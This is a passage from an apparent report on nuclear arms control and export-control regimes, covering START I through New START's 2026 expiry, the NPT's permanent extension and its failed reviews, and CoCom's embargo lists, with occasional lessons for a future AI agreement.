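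In May 1992 Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Belarus, Russia and the United States signed the Lisbon Protocol, which made all four Soviet successor states parties to START I. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus also promised to give up nuclear weapons. Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2026) credits the protocol with saving the treaty, but Ukraine took another two and a half years to settle its terms for disarming. In January 1994 Russia promised Ukraine reactor fuel in return for the warheads, and the United States offered money. That December Russia, the United States and Britain gave Ukraine assurances that they would respect its borders, and START I took effect the same day.

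The existing treaty text supplied ceilings, definitions and inspection procedures that five governments would otherwise have had to negotiate during a political collapse. Each successor state also had its own reasons to agree. Russia wanted to be the only one of them to keep nuclear weapons, while the others needed recognition and money. Ukraine could not have launched the missiles on its soil without codes held in Moscow.

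The last warheads left Ukraine for Russia in 1996, a transfer Ukraine could not easily reverse. In exchange, Russia had given security assurances, which it broke in 2014, when it annexed Crimea, and again in 2022.

START I cut each side's strategic nuclear weapons by about 40 per cent, from a little over 10,000 to 6,000. Good Authority, which gives that starting total, writes that the treaty removed roughly 80 per cent of all strategic nuclear weapons then in existence, but only New START's later ceiling of 1,550 amounts to a cut that large.

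### Two American withdrawals

The ABM Treaty originally allowed each side 200 interceptor missiles at two sites. A 1974 protocol cut this to 100 at one site. The reasoning was that a state able to shoot down a retaliatory strike might be tempted to attack first, and that its rival would build more missiles to get through. Either party could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, arguing that the United States needed defences against terrorists and smaller hostile states.

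By 2001 the United States had become much stronger than Russia, which could do little when Washington decided to leave the ABM Treaty. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but signed SORT with Bush in May 2002. The day after the US withdrawal took effect that June, Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. Both countries had ratified START II, but it never took effect.

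Russia's larger response came 16 years later, in March 2018, when Putin presented a set of new weapons and blamed the American withdrawal for them. One was Avangard, a glider that Good Authority says Russia designed specifically to get past Western missile defences. By 2017 the United States had deployed only 44 long-range interceptors, fewer than the 100 the treaty had allowed, though it had placed them to defend the whole country, which the treaty had forbidden. Cost and technical difficulty would evidently have kept American defences small for a long time without any treaty.

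The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty by 1991. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019. By then China, which was never a party, had built a large force of missiles of the kind the treaty banned. Sixteen days after withdrawing, the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), it has since sent launchers to the Philippines and, for exercises in 2025, to Japan, and these would also have broken the treaty.

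The INF case shows that detecting violations achieves little without an agreed response. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no known major failure in the verification systems of the INF Treaty, START I and New START, and reports that they caught every known attempt at a serious violation. Violations that nobody noticed would not appear in this record, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. But even if there were none, the United States could not make Russia stop after catching it, and could only tolerate the missile or abandon the ban.

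### What New START required

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010. Each side could deploy at most 1,550 strategic warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and could have at most 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those out of service. The limit on the total stopped either side from keeping a large reserve that it could quickly bring into use. The warhead figure was partly a convention, because each bomber counted as one warhead however many weapons it could carry.

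Satellite images show silos, submarines and bombers, but not how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, so the treaty relied on inspectors to count them. Each side could make up to 18 short-notice visits a year, and on some of them its inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads. CFR's *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026), a set of interviews with former officials and negotiators, recounts that the negotiators even specified that inspectors could bring flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape". The two governments also exchanged data regularly, promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and took disputes to a joint commission.

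New START nearly ended after ten years. In late 2020 Donald Trump's first administration offered a short extension if Russia accepted new verification and a freeze on warheads. Russia refused the offer. Joe Biden became president on 20 January 2021, and within two weeks the two governments had extended the treaty by the full five years. The balance of forces and the Russian government had not changed in the previous month, so the extension happened because the new American president wanted it. The treaty's extension clause still mattered, because it let Biden act without a Senate vote, while a new treaty would have needed the support of two thirds of the Senate.

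### From suspension to expiry

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. On 21 February 2023, a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putin announced that Russia would suspend its participation in the treaty. His conditions for resuming were that the United States end its support for Ukraine and that Britain and France join the arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now* interprets the suspension as an attempt to discourage American aid to Ukraine, which continued.

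New START had a withdrawal clause but no provision for suspension. Russia suspended it anyway, which let it end verification while saying it would keep to the caps. A month later, a Russian diplomat announced that Moscow had also stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). The United States then withheld its own data.

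Russia seems to have stayed close to the caps. The State Department judged in January 2025 that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for parts of 2024, but was highly confident that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits. The Federation of American Scientists says this assessment relied on intelligence sources such as satellites, without on-site inspections.

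The two countries could not extend the treaty again, because its terms allowed only one extension. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing its central limits for a year after it expired, without verification, if the United States did the same. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but in January 2026 he said of the treaty, "If it expires, it expires." His government never replied formally to Putin's offer.

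New START expired on 5 February 2026. Hours later Trump called it "badly negotiated" and said it was being "grossly" violated (Sasipornkarn, 2026, *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*). He wanted experts to write a modernised treaty. American and Russian representatives in Abu Dhabi had reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding, and Putin's spokesman confirmed this (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). But on 17 February Christopher Yeaw, the responsible American official, said he knew of no such agreement.

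Some Americans thought it was right to let the treaty expire. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, defends Trump's decision and quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who argued that Russia had stopped implementing the treaty in 2023 and that "a treaty requires at least two parties". Rubio was right about verification, but the evidence supports him less on the caps, since the State Department had found no large breach of them.

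### Events since February 2026

Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament six days after the treaty expired that Russia would stay within the old limits only as long as the United States did. Both governments made the same conditional pledge in 1977. This time the United States has made no matching promise, and neither side has inspectors or regular data to check whether the other has exceeded the limits.

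In May, Putin and Xi Jinping criticised the United States for letting the treaty lapse, according to Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible N-policy at summit* (2026). Trump said Xi had responded "very positively" to the idea of a three-way deal, according to Kurdistan24's *Trump Says Xi Responded 'Very Positively' to Potential U.S.-China-Russia Nuclear Deal*. In October Trump told an American broadcaster that talks with Russia and China on reductions had already begun, but gave no details, according to Kommersant's *Трамп* (2026).

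The three leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The last of the four points in their joint statement, printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The statement does not mention limits or a date for talks. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal negotiations soon, according to Interfax's *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) confirmed in December that no negotiations had begun, and noted that the same three powers had signed stronger language on disarmament in 2022.

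Either side could exceed the old limits quickly, because the extra warheads already exist in storage. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load bombers within days or weeks, with up to 800 weapons available. Adding a realistic 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines would take many months, and doubling the 400 on its land-based missiles would take years. Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. If both sides loaded all they could, each arsenal could nearly double, though the Federation thinks that highly unlikely. After the naval treaties ended, fleets stayed near their old limits for several years because battleships took so long to build, but loading stored warheads involves much less delay.

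Cost may limit both arsenals now that New START has expired. Both countries planned their new missiles, submarines and bombers on the assumption that the treaty's limits would hold, and the American programmes are late and over budget. CSIS's *Three Truths About the End of New START* argues that the expiry need not lead to an arms race or a massive American build-up. A moderate increase looks more likely. Congress has set aside $62 million to restore submarine missile tubes that the United States had disabled to comply with the treaty, and CFR expects a modest rise in deployed weapons in the coming years.

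### Why nobody renewed the limits

The war in Ukraine explains the end of verification better than the end of the caps. It gave Russia a reason to shut out inspectors and made American politicians unwilling to trust Russia. But a government that still sees an advantage in mutual limits can propose them to an enemy, as Russia did in September 2025, when it offered to keep the caps while the war continued. The United States did not take up the offer.

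American officials stressed the need to include China. Undersecretary of State Thomas DiNanno told a disarmament conference that a treaty with "only one nuclear power is simply inappropriate in 2026" (RFE/RL, 2026). China has more than 600 warheads and, by Pentagon estimates, could have over 1,000 by 2030, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. China says the other two must make deep cuts first, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*.

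This is a serious objection to another long treaty with Russia alone, but a poor reason to refuse one more year of limits. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator of New START, told senators that an extra year "would not prejudice any of the vital steps" the United States was taking in response to China, according to TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*. The extra year would also have delayed a Russian build-up.

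The naval powers had dealt with the same problem in 1930 by including an escape clause in the London treaty that let them exceed their limits if an outsider's shipbuilding threatened them. New START had no such clause, so a government worried about China could only accept the old ceiling or give up the treaty. Russia has a similar complaint about Britain and France. In October 2026 Putin's spokesman said that talks could not ignore their arsenals, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, and France has announced that it will enlarge its own.

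Weapons the treaty did not cover were a real grievance but probably a minor cause. DiNanno called Russia's lead in short-range nuclear weapons an "intolerable disadvantage", but New START had never covered them and the Senate had approved it anyway. Some newer systems were less of a gap than critics suggested. Avangard, which Russia showed to American inspectors in 2019, flies on a long-range missile that counted under the treaty. The treaty did leave out a nuclear-powered torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, but these were few and mostly experimental.

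American domestic politics is the explanation that best fits the timing. Trump declined a simple extension in 2020, Biden accepted one within two weeks of taking office, and Trump let the last offer lapse in 2026. China's nuclear build-up gave Trump a better argument for refusing the second time, but his attitude to the treaty had hardly changed.

### What outlasted each treaty

| Treaty | What continued | What stopped |
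|---|---|---|
| SALT I | Both sides' launcher limits, into the 1980s | The legal obligation |
| ABM Treaty | Small American defences, for about two decades | The ban on defending a whole country; any prospect of START II |
| SALT II | Definitions that negotiators reused in START I | American observance, in 1986 |
| INF Treaty | The destruction of 2,692 older missiles | The ban on building new ones |
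| START I | Lower force levels; inspection methods that New START adopted | Inspections, for more than a year |
| SORT | Its reductions, which New START took further | Little, because New START replaced it at once |
| New START | Notices of missile launches; Russia's conditional pledge | Inspections, data exchanges, the joint commission and the promise to leave satellites alone |

The two sides have often kept to limits on numbers after those limits stopped being legally binding, for several years after SALT I and for at least a short time after New START. But inspections require one government to admit another's officers to its missile bases, and governments have done that only under a treaty in force. The weaker treaties provided for little inspection, and SALT I relied on satellites for verification. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026)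 notes that SORT had fewer verification measures than START I. In practice, SORT depended on START I's inspectors until 2009.

The launch notices survived because a separate 1988 agreement also requires them, and Russia said it would continue to observe that agreement after suspending New START. Drafters can likewise give a useful procedure its own legal basis so that it can continue after the limits end.

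The promise not to interfere with satellites had no such protection. It first appeared in the two agreements of 1972, then in the INF Treaty, START I and New START. Because these agreements overlapped, the promise, unlike the caps, was continuously in force for 53 years. CFR warns that if an early-warning satellite now goes blind, analysts may suspect that an attack is under way.

The effects of losing inspections will probably appear gradually. Michael Elliott, who represented the American military in the New START talks, told the Council on Foreign Relations that intelligence estimates will span a wider range and that commanders facing more uncertainty will "probably ask for more stuff". People who know how to run inspections are also retiring without successors. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the two sides arrange their launchers and bombers so that satellites can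 check them without on-site visits. Satellites still could not count the warheads inside a missile, where both sides can now add more.

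## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: a 25-year term made permanent

The US-Russian treaties limited the arsenals of two states that already had thousands of nuclear weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968, aimed to stop other states from building any. It entered into force on 5 March 1970 for an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members made it permanent.

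### Two classes of member

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. India, which first tested a device in 1974, would have to disarm before joining.

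Non-nuclear members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses. In return, they keep the right to civil nuclear technology, and the nuclear-weapon states promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons. In Article VI, all members undertake to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

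The non-nuclear members' side of this bargain is easier to check than the nuclear-weapon states' side. Inspectors can measure the fuel in a reactor, but Article VI, on disarmament, sets no deadline or target and provides for no inspectors. Even against non-nuclear members, enforcement is indirect. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the IAEA can only report a violation to the UN Security Council, which decides whether to impose sanctions or use force. All five nuclear-weapon states can veto the Council's decisions.

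Members can hold a conference every five years to review how the treaty is working. Amending the treaty is very difficult because a majority of all members must approve, including every nuclear-weapon state and every member that sits on the IAEA's board.

Article X lets a state withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and explain the events. This notice period is fairly short. Finke suggests four months for an AI agreement, and reports that even four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements.

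### Why several states refused a permanent treaty

From the start, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted a treaty of unlimited duration. Italy's delegate, Caracciolo, objected in the Geneva negotiations that "it is not the lot of man to pledge eternity", according to the minutes of the ENDC, the eighteen-nation committee that drafted the treaty. He pointed out that few treaties had survived even one generation, and feared that an unrealistic promise of permanence would weaken this one.

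Australia considered even a 25-year term too long. Its atomic energy officials were confident they could build a weapon at short notice. According to declassified American records in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, Australia's prime minister opposed giving up the option of building one for 25 years without knowing how the situation would change. West Germany also hesitated, despite special American guarantees.

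These governments did not know which of their neighbours would join, whether inspections would handicap their nuclear industries, or whether the treaty would hinder European integration. Under the compromise in Article X, a conference would meet after 25 years and decide by majority whether the treaty should "continue in force indefinitely" or for one or more further fixed periods. *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension* (Selezneva, 2025) describes broad consensus behind this formula, but West Germany and Italy ratified the treaty only in 1975, and Japan in 1976.

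### A trial period for treaties

In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos uses the NPT as a case study for a theory of how long agreements should last. She asks how states can make credible commitments when they do not know how the benefits will be divided. She compares an agreement to an experience good, a product whose quality buyers discover only by using it.

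In the simplest version of her model, two risk-averse states choose between one agreement lasting two periods and two agreements lasting one period each, with a renegotiation in between. Renegotiating and breaking an agreement early both reduce payoffs.

Suppose a deal yields 100 in each period for two states to share. One will get 80 and the other 20, but neither knows which, so each expects 50 on average. Suppose also that each state values a gain at its square root, a common way to represent dislike of risk. An even chance of 80 or 20 is then worth the same to each state as a certain 45, because the average of √80 and √20 equals √45. A second negotiation that reset the shares to 50 each would therefore be worth 5 to each state.

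| Shares the deal might produce | Certain amount each state would accept instead | Gain from resetting to 50 each |
|---|---|---|
| 60 or 40 | 49.5 | 0.5 |
| 80 or 20 | 45 | 5 |
| 90 or 10 | 40 | 10 |

If the second negotiation reduces each state's payoff by 2, a fixed term is worth having in the lower two rows but not in the first. The more uncertain the parties are, the more they gain from a chance to renegotiate.

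The example assumes that the states can tell after one period how the deal has divided the gains. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* calls everything else that affects the outcome "noise". If there is so much noise that the states learn nothing, the second negotiation cannot improve on 45 and still subtracts 2, so they do better with one long agreement.

A fixed term can also prevent a breach. A state that gets a payoff of 20 from a permanent agreement, but could get 30 without one, will probably leave. It may stay until the end of a short agreement if breaking it would leave it worse off than waiting. In the general version of the model, states can follow an initial fixed term with a permanent agreement, as the NPT's members did.

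Unlike the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, coffee exporters kept renewing their agreement for fixed terms. In 1962, Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large market shares, while African producers expected to grow. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) argues that the dispute over quotas would have been intractable without an end date. The parties changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. Koremenos concludes that scholars should measure how long the cooperation lasts rather than how long each agreement does, and on that measure an expired treaty with a successor is not a failure.

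### How common fixed terms are

To test the theory, Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection, most of them from 1970 to 1999. One group of researchers coded the problem each agreement addressed and a separate group coded its terms, so that knowledge of one could not influence the coding of the other. About 60 per cent of the agreements involved high uncertainty about the consequences of cooperation, and these were more likely to have an end date.

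Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, reports that the typical agreement has a fixed term. Over 80 per cent of economic agreements have one, as do just over half of environmental agreements. About half of security treaties do, with an average term of five years, according to Koremenos's figures cited in *Networked Nonproliferation*, Michal Onderco's history of the NPT's extension. The NPT's initial 25-year term was five times that average. The opening chapter of Koremenos's book, *(Re)discovering the continent*, adds that the typical agreement has a withdrawal clause and that 96 per cent of the sample has some kind of flexibility.

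Fixed terms may also make agreements quicker to reach. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as fixed-term and other short agreements. This fits Fearon's argument that states bargain harder over a deal that will last. However, states may choose permanent treaties for subjects that are difficult to negotiate anyway. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that the legal and institutional setting of negotiations also significantly influences the term states choose.

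### The bargain of 1995

By 1995 the members had seen how the treaty worked in practice. It had not prevented European integration, and Japan and West Germany had built large nuclear power industries under inspection. South Africa had dismantled its six weapons and joined in 1991, and France and China had joined in 1992.

The review and extension conference met in New York from 17 April to 12 May. The United States led the campaign for a permanent treaty and feared that the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, would block it. Indonesia and several others proposed renewable terms of 25 years. The Acronym Institute, which followed the conference, explained that many non-nuclear states saw the reviews every five years and periodic decisions on extension as their only leverage over the nuclear powers.

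The nuclear powers made some concessions before the conference opened. In March, negotiators in Geneva agreed on a mandate for talks to ban the production of nuclear material for weapons. On 11 April, the Security Council adopted a resolution that updated the nuclear powers' 1968 promises to help a non-nuclear state under nuclear attack.

In New York, members accepted a package that extended the treaty indefinitely, strengthened the review process and set out a list of aims, including a nuclear test ban by 1996. The package also included a resolution, which Arab states had demanded, calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Supporters of a permanent extension had gathered more than 100 sponsors, enough for a majority, and the conference adopted the extension on 11 May without a vote.

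The sequence fits Koremenos's theory, but two features of the case do not. First, in her model states renegotiate in response to what they have learned, and their bargaining power stays the same. By 1995 the Soviet Union had been gone for more than three years and the United States was unusually powerful, which may explain the result as well as learning does. Second, members could see that few states had built nuclear weapons since 1970, but not how much of that was due to the treaty. In her model, this much noise makes a trial period less useful.

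### Forecasts and results

President John F. Kennedy said in 1963 that he was haunted by the thought that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the five that the treaty recognises, and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

The US Senate's hearings on the treaty produced more specific predictions, in lists of 23 countries that might be able to build nuclear weapons. They included Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland and West Germany. Only four of the 23 ever built them: India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. North Korea was not on the lists. But the lists were based on ability, and many of the countries had never shown much interest in building weapons, so the gap between forecast and result exaggerates what the treaty achieved.

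All four built their first weapons while outside the treaty. North Korea is the only state that has joined it and gone on to build a bomb. This record is weaker evidence of the NPT's success than it seems, because a government that wanted nuclear weapons had good reason not to join.

A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. One hundred states have little interest in nuclear weapons, and 2 per cent of them start a programme. Another 20 have a strong interest, and half of them start one. All of the first group join a treaty, but only four of the second do. If the treaty has no effect, 4 of its 104 members start programmes (3.8 per cent), compared with 8 of the 16 outsiders (50 per cent). Members then look 13 times less likely to start a programme. Only a comparison of members and outsiders with the same interest in weapons would show that the treaty did not cause the difference.

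Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu attempted that kind of comparison in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Their statistical analysis adjusts for differences that made some states more likely than others to ratify, including underlying preferences that researchers cannot observe directly and must estimate. After this adjustment, states that ratified were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and Fuhrmann and Lupu concluded that the treaty had played an important part in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

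Their study is stronger evidence than a simple count of members and outsiders, but its result depends on how well they estimated those preferences. A government that had already privately decided against building a bomb may have ratified for that reason, and a statistician could mistake the effect of that decision for an effect of the treaty. There have also been few nuclear weapons programmes, so a handful of cases can strongly influence the result.

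### Pressure from the superpowers

The rival explanation is that the superpowers stopped the spread of nuclear weapons themselves, by protecting their allies and threatening to withdraw protection from any that tried to build a bomb. They had the means to do so. An account published by the IAEA says the Soviet Union completely controlled the nuclear activities of its Warsaw Pact allies. Although the allies were displeased, it was willing to open these activities to inspection if West Germany accepted inspection too.

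West Germany was the main concern in Paris as well. In an April 1968 memorandum, *The Question of the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs expected the treaty to internationalise West Germany's non-nuclear status. West Germany had promised its Western allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons, so for West Germany the treaty extended an existing commitment to a wider group of states.

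South Korea and Taiwan best support the pressure explanation. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 while it had a secret weapons programme. In January 1976, under heavy American pressure, it cancelled the purchase of a French plant that could have supplied plutonium. Taiwan ratified in 1970 but continued weapons research until the United States forced it to stop in 1988. The treaty alone had not been enough to stop either country, and Washington had influence over both because they depended on American protection.

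Superpower pressure explains less about states outside the alliances. Sweden was neutral and had a serious weapons programme, which it wound down in the 1960s before joining the NPT. Argentina and Brazil, whose rivalry had driven both nuclear programmes, opened their facilities to each other's inspectors in the early 1990s, several years before either joined the treaty. The treaty does not explain these decisions very well either. The governments seem instead to have judged that nuclear weapons were not worth having.

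The American records from 1968 suggest how a treaty could still matter to governments like these. Pakistan would not sign because India would not, and Argentina and Chile held back because of Brazil. Such a state may prefer to have no nuclear weapons as long as its rival has none, but fear that the rival will get them first. If so, neither state wants to cheat on a rival that complies, and the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier does not apply. Each state only needs to be confident that the other is complying, which a treaty with inspectors can make possible. In that case both explanations are partly right, because the states are following their own interests but could not safely do so without the rules.

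That argument depends on inspectors being able to detect cheating. Baker finds that the IAEA's original system focused on sites governments had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq, a member since 1969, came close to building a weapon despite inspections. After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, governments greatly strengthened the system. Baker notes that the programmes inspectors missed were all abandoned or discovered by others before they produced a weapon.

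### North Korea's disputed exit

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 at the urging of the Soviet Union, which had promised it nuclear power reactors. Inspectors arrived in 1992 and found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had admitted. They asked to see two more sites. In March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw, then suspended the notice after talks with the United States, one day before the three-month notice period ended.

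In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and new reactors. That deal broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the treaty would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the required notice period in 1993.

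Other governments disputed this. Article X does not specify whether a state can suspend its notice for ten years and then resume it, or who should judge whether a state's reasons are good enough. The members have never agreed on North Korea's status. Finke writes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. A 2011 fact sheet, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, counts 188 parties, excluding North Korea, while the UN's current total of 191 includes it.

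The dispute has had little practical effect. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006, less than four years after leaving, and has tested five more since. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons. A longer notice period would have given other states more time to respond, but it probably would not have changed North Korea's mind, since those states had known about its plutonium for a decade.

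### Iran and the failed reviews

Iran has broken its obligations without leaving the treaty. An opposition group exposed its secret nuclear work in 2002, and the IAEA found Iran in violation and reported it to the Security Council. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited its programme and accepted more inspections in return for sanctions relief. According to Wasil and colleagues, Iran was still complying when the United States abandoned the deal in 2018, and began to exceed the deal's limits as American sanctions tightened.

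The United States and Israel attacked Iran in June 2025 and began a second war on 28 February 2026. Their targets included nuclear facilities under IAEA inspection. Iran still attended the NPT review conference in New York two months later as a member. Iran had stayed in the treaty and had no bomb when it was attacked, whereas North Korea, which left the treaty and built one, has not been attacked. North Korea's alliance with China and its artillery, which could devastate Seoul, may also have deterred an attack, but the contrast still gives a threatened government a reason to prefer North Korea's course.

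The conference closed on 22 May without an agreed document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on a line stating that Iran can never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected the line and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward.

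The text had already lost much of its substance because the five nuclear-weapon states, which disagreed about most things, worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the deletions included a call for a successor to New START and the principle that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the Iran war and the nuclear powers' refusal to discuss disarmament seriously.

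The members had also failed to agree in 2015 and 2022. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, notes that this was the first time three reviews in a row had failed. Members remain bound by the treaty whether or not a review succeeds, and they have scheduled the next one for 2031. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, concludes that governments still voice strong support for the treaty but have done little to act on it.

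### What permanence gained and gave up

Under the renewable 25-year terms that Indonesia and others proposed in 1995, the members would have had to decide again in 2020, between two failed reviews. A majority would probably have voted to continue, but repeated votes would put the treaty at some risk. If each vote had a 90 per cent chance of success and one defeat ended the treaty, it would have about a 66 per cent chance of surviving four votes, or a century. A permanent treaty avoids this risk and spares governments from planning for a world without it as each deadline approaches.

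In 1995 the non-nuclear states gave up the power to make the nuclear states ask for an extension. Most of the commitments they received in exchange have produced little. Negotiators finished the test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force. The talks on nuclear material for weapons have not produced a treaty, and the Middle East still has no zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The United States blocked agreement at the 2015 review over a proposal for a conference on that zone. In 2026 the members could not agree on a document that would have reaffirmed the 1995 commitments, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026).

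An end date probably would not have won them much more, however. During the first 16 years of the treaty's fixed term, the world's nuclear stockpile grew from about 38,000 warheads to about 70,000. It then fell, mainly because the Cold War was ending, and kept falling for years after 1995. The review conferences did not work much better before the extension either. Two of the four held before 1995 failed to produce an agreed document, compared with four of the six held since. Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995* also counts 1995 as a success, although that conference agreed on the extension package, not a review of the treaty.

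The non-nuclear states' threat to let the treaty lapse was weak because they would have suffered most if it had. Egypt or Indonesia might resent the American arsenal, but each had more to fear from a neighbour with nuclear weapons.

Any member can still threaten to leave under Article X, which requires three months' notice, but the threat gives a state little leverage unless it could build a weapon. In July 2026, after the failed review, Völkerrechtsblog's *Wind of (Nuclear) Change* argued that Germany could in certain circumstances lawfully leave the NPT, or use that freedom to bargain for credible security guarantees. Few of the states that in 1995 wanted to keep a periodic vote could credibly make such a threat. Losing that vote therefore left most members without a bargaining tool, except for the few that are both able to build nuclear weapons and worried about their protection.

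## CoCom: forty-four years of shared controls on technology exports

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies also tried to keep many other technologies, from jet engines to computers, out of Soviet hands. They coordinated this through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which operated without a treaty from 1950 to 1994. Its members drew up common lists of goods and agreed not to sell the most sensitive ones to communist countries unless every other member consented.

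CoCom was an agreement among allies to restrict technology exports to a rival, unlike the naval and nuclear treaties, in which rivals agreed to mutual limits. The allies still faced a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because any one of them could profit by selling what the others withheld.

### A committee without a charter

According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), NATO governments could not and did not want to match the Soviet bloc's numbers of soldiers and conventional weapons, so in the early 1950s they decided to rely on better technology. Export controls were meant to protect that advantage, which would shrink if the Soviet Union could buy the same technology.

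The United States, Britain and France led the talks that settled CoCom's framework in November 1949. CoCom began work in Paris on 1 January 1950, with Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg as the other members. Eight more countries had joined by 1953, including West Germany and Japan. Spain joined in the 1980s, and Australia became the seventeenth and last member in April 1989.

In *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, doubted that CoCom's founders had ever written their agreement down. Members had no legal duty to attend meetings or obey decisions, and CoCom did not publish its control lists. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel 1989) puts its staff at about a dozen and its budget at roughly $500,000 a year.

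This informality probably helped CoCom survive. West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that CoCom would collapse if national parliaments had to ratify it, because governments would then have to defend the embargo in public. France in particular did not want to acknowledge CoCom openly.

American aid helped bring the allies into CoCom. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe about $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe totaled about $1.8 billion. In the Battle Act of 1951, Congress threatened to cut off aid to any country that sold restricted goods to the communist bloc, but no president ever cut it off. The law allowed a president to continue aid if stopping it would harm American security, and CoCom's approval of a sale gave him grounds to do so.

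### The lists

CoCom kept one list for weapons, another for nuclear materials and equipment, and a third for industrial goods with possible military uses. Members rarely argued about the first two. They divided the industrial list into goods they would not sell without special permission, goods they would sell only in limited quantities, and goods they would sell but whose use they would monitor.

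Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre estimated the number of embargoed items from published national lists and private interviews. The Office of Technology Assessment reprinted their figures, some of which appear below.

| Date | Embargoed items | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 | Founding |
| January 1952 | 285 | Korean War |
| August 1954 | 170 | First review, a year after the Korean armistice |
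| July 1958 | 118 | Second review |
| August 1965 | 161 | After the fourth review |
| March 1976 | 149 | After the seventh review |

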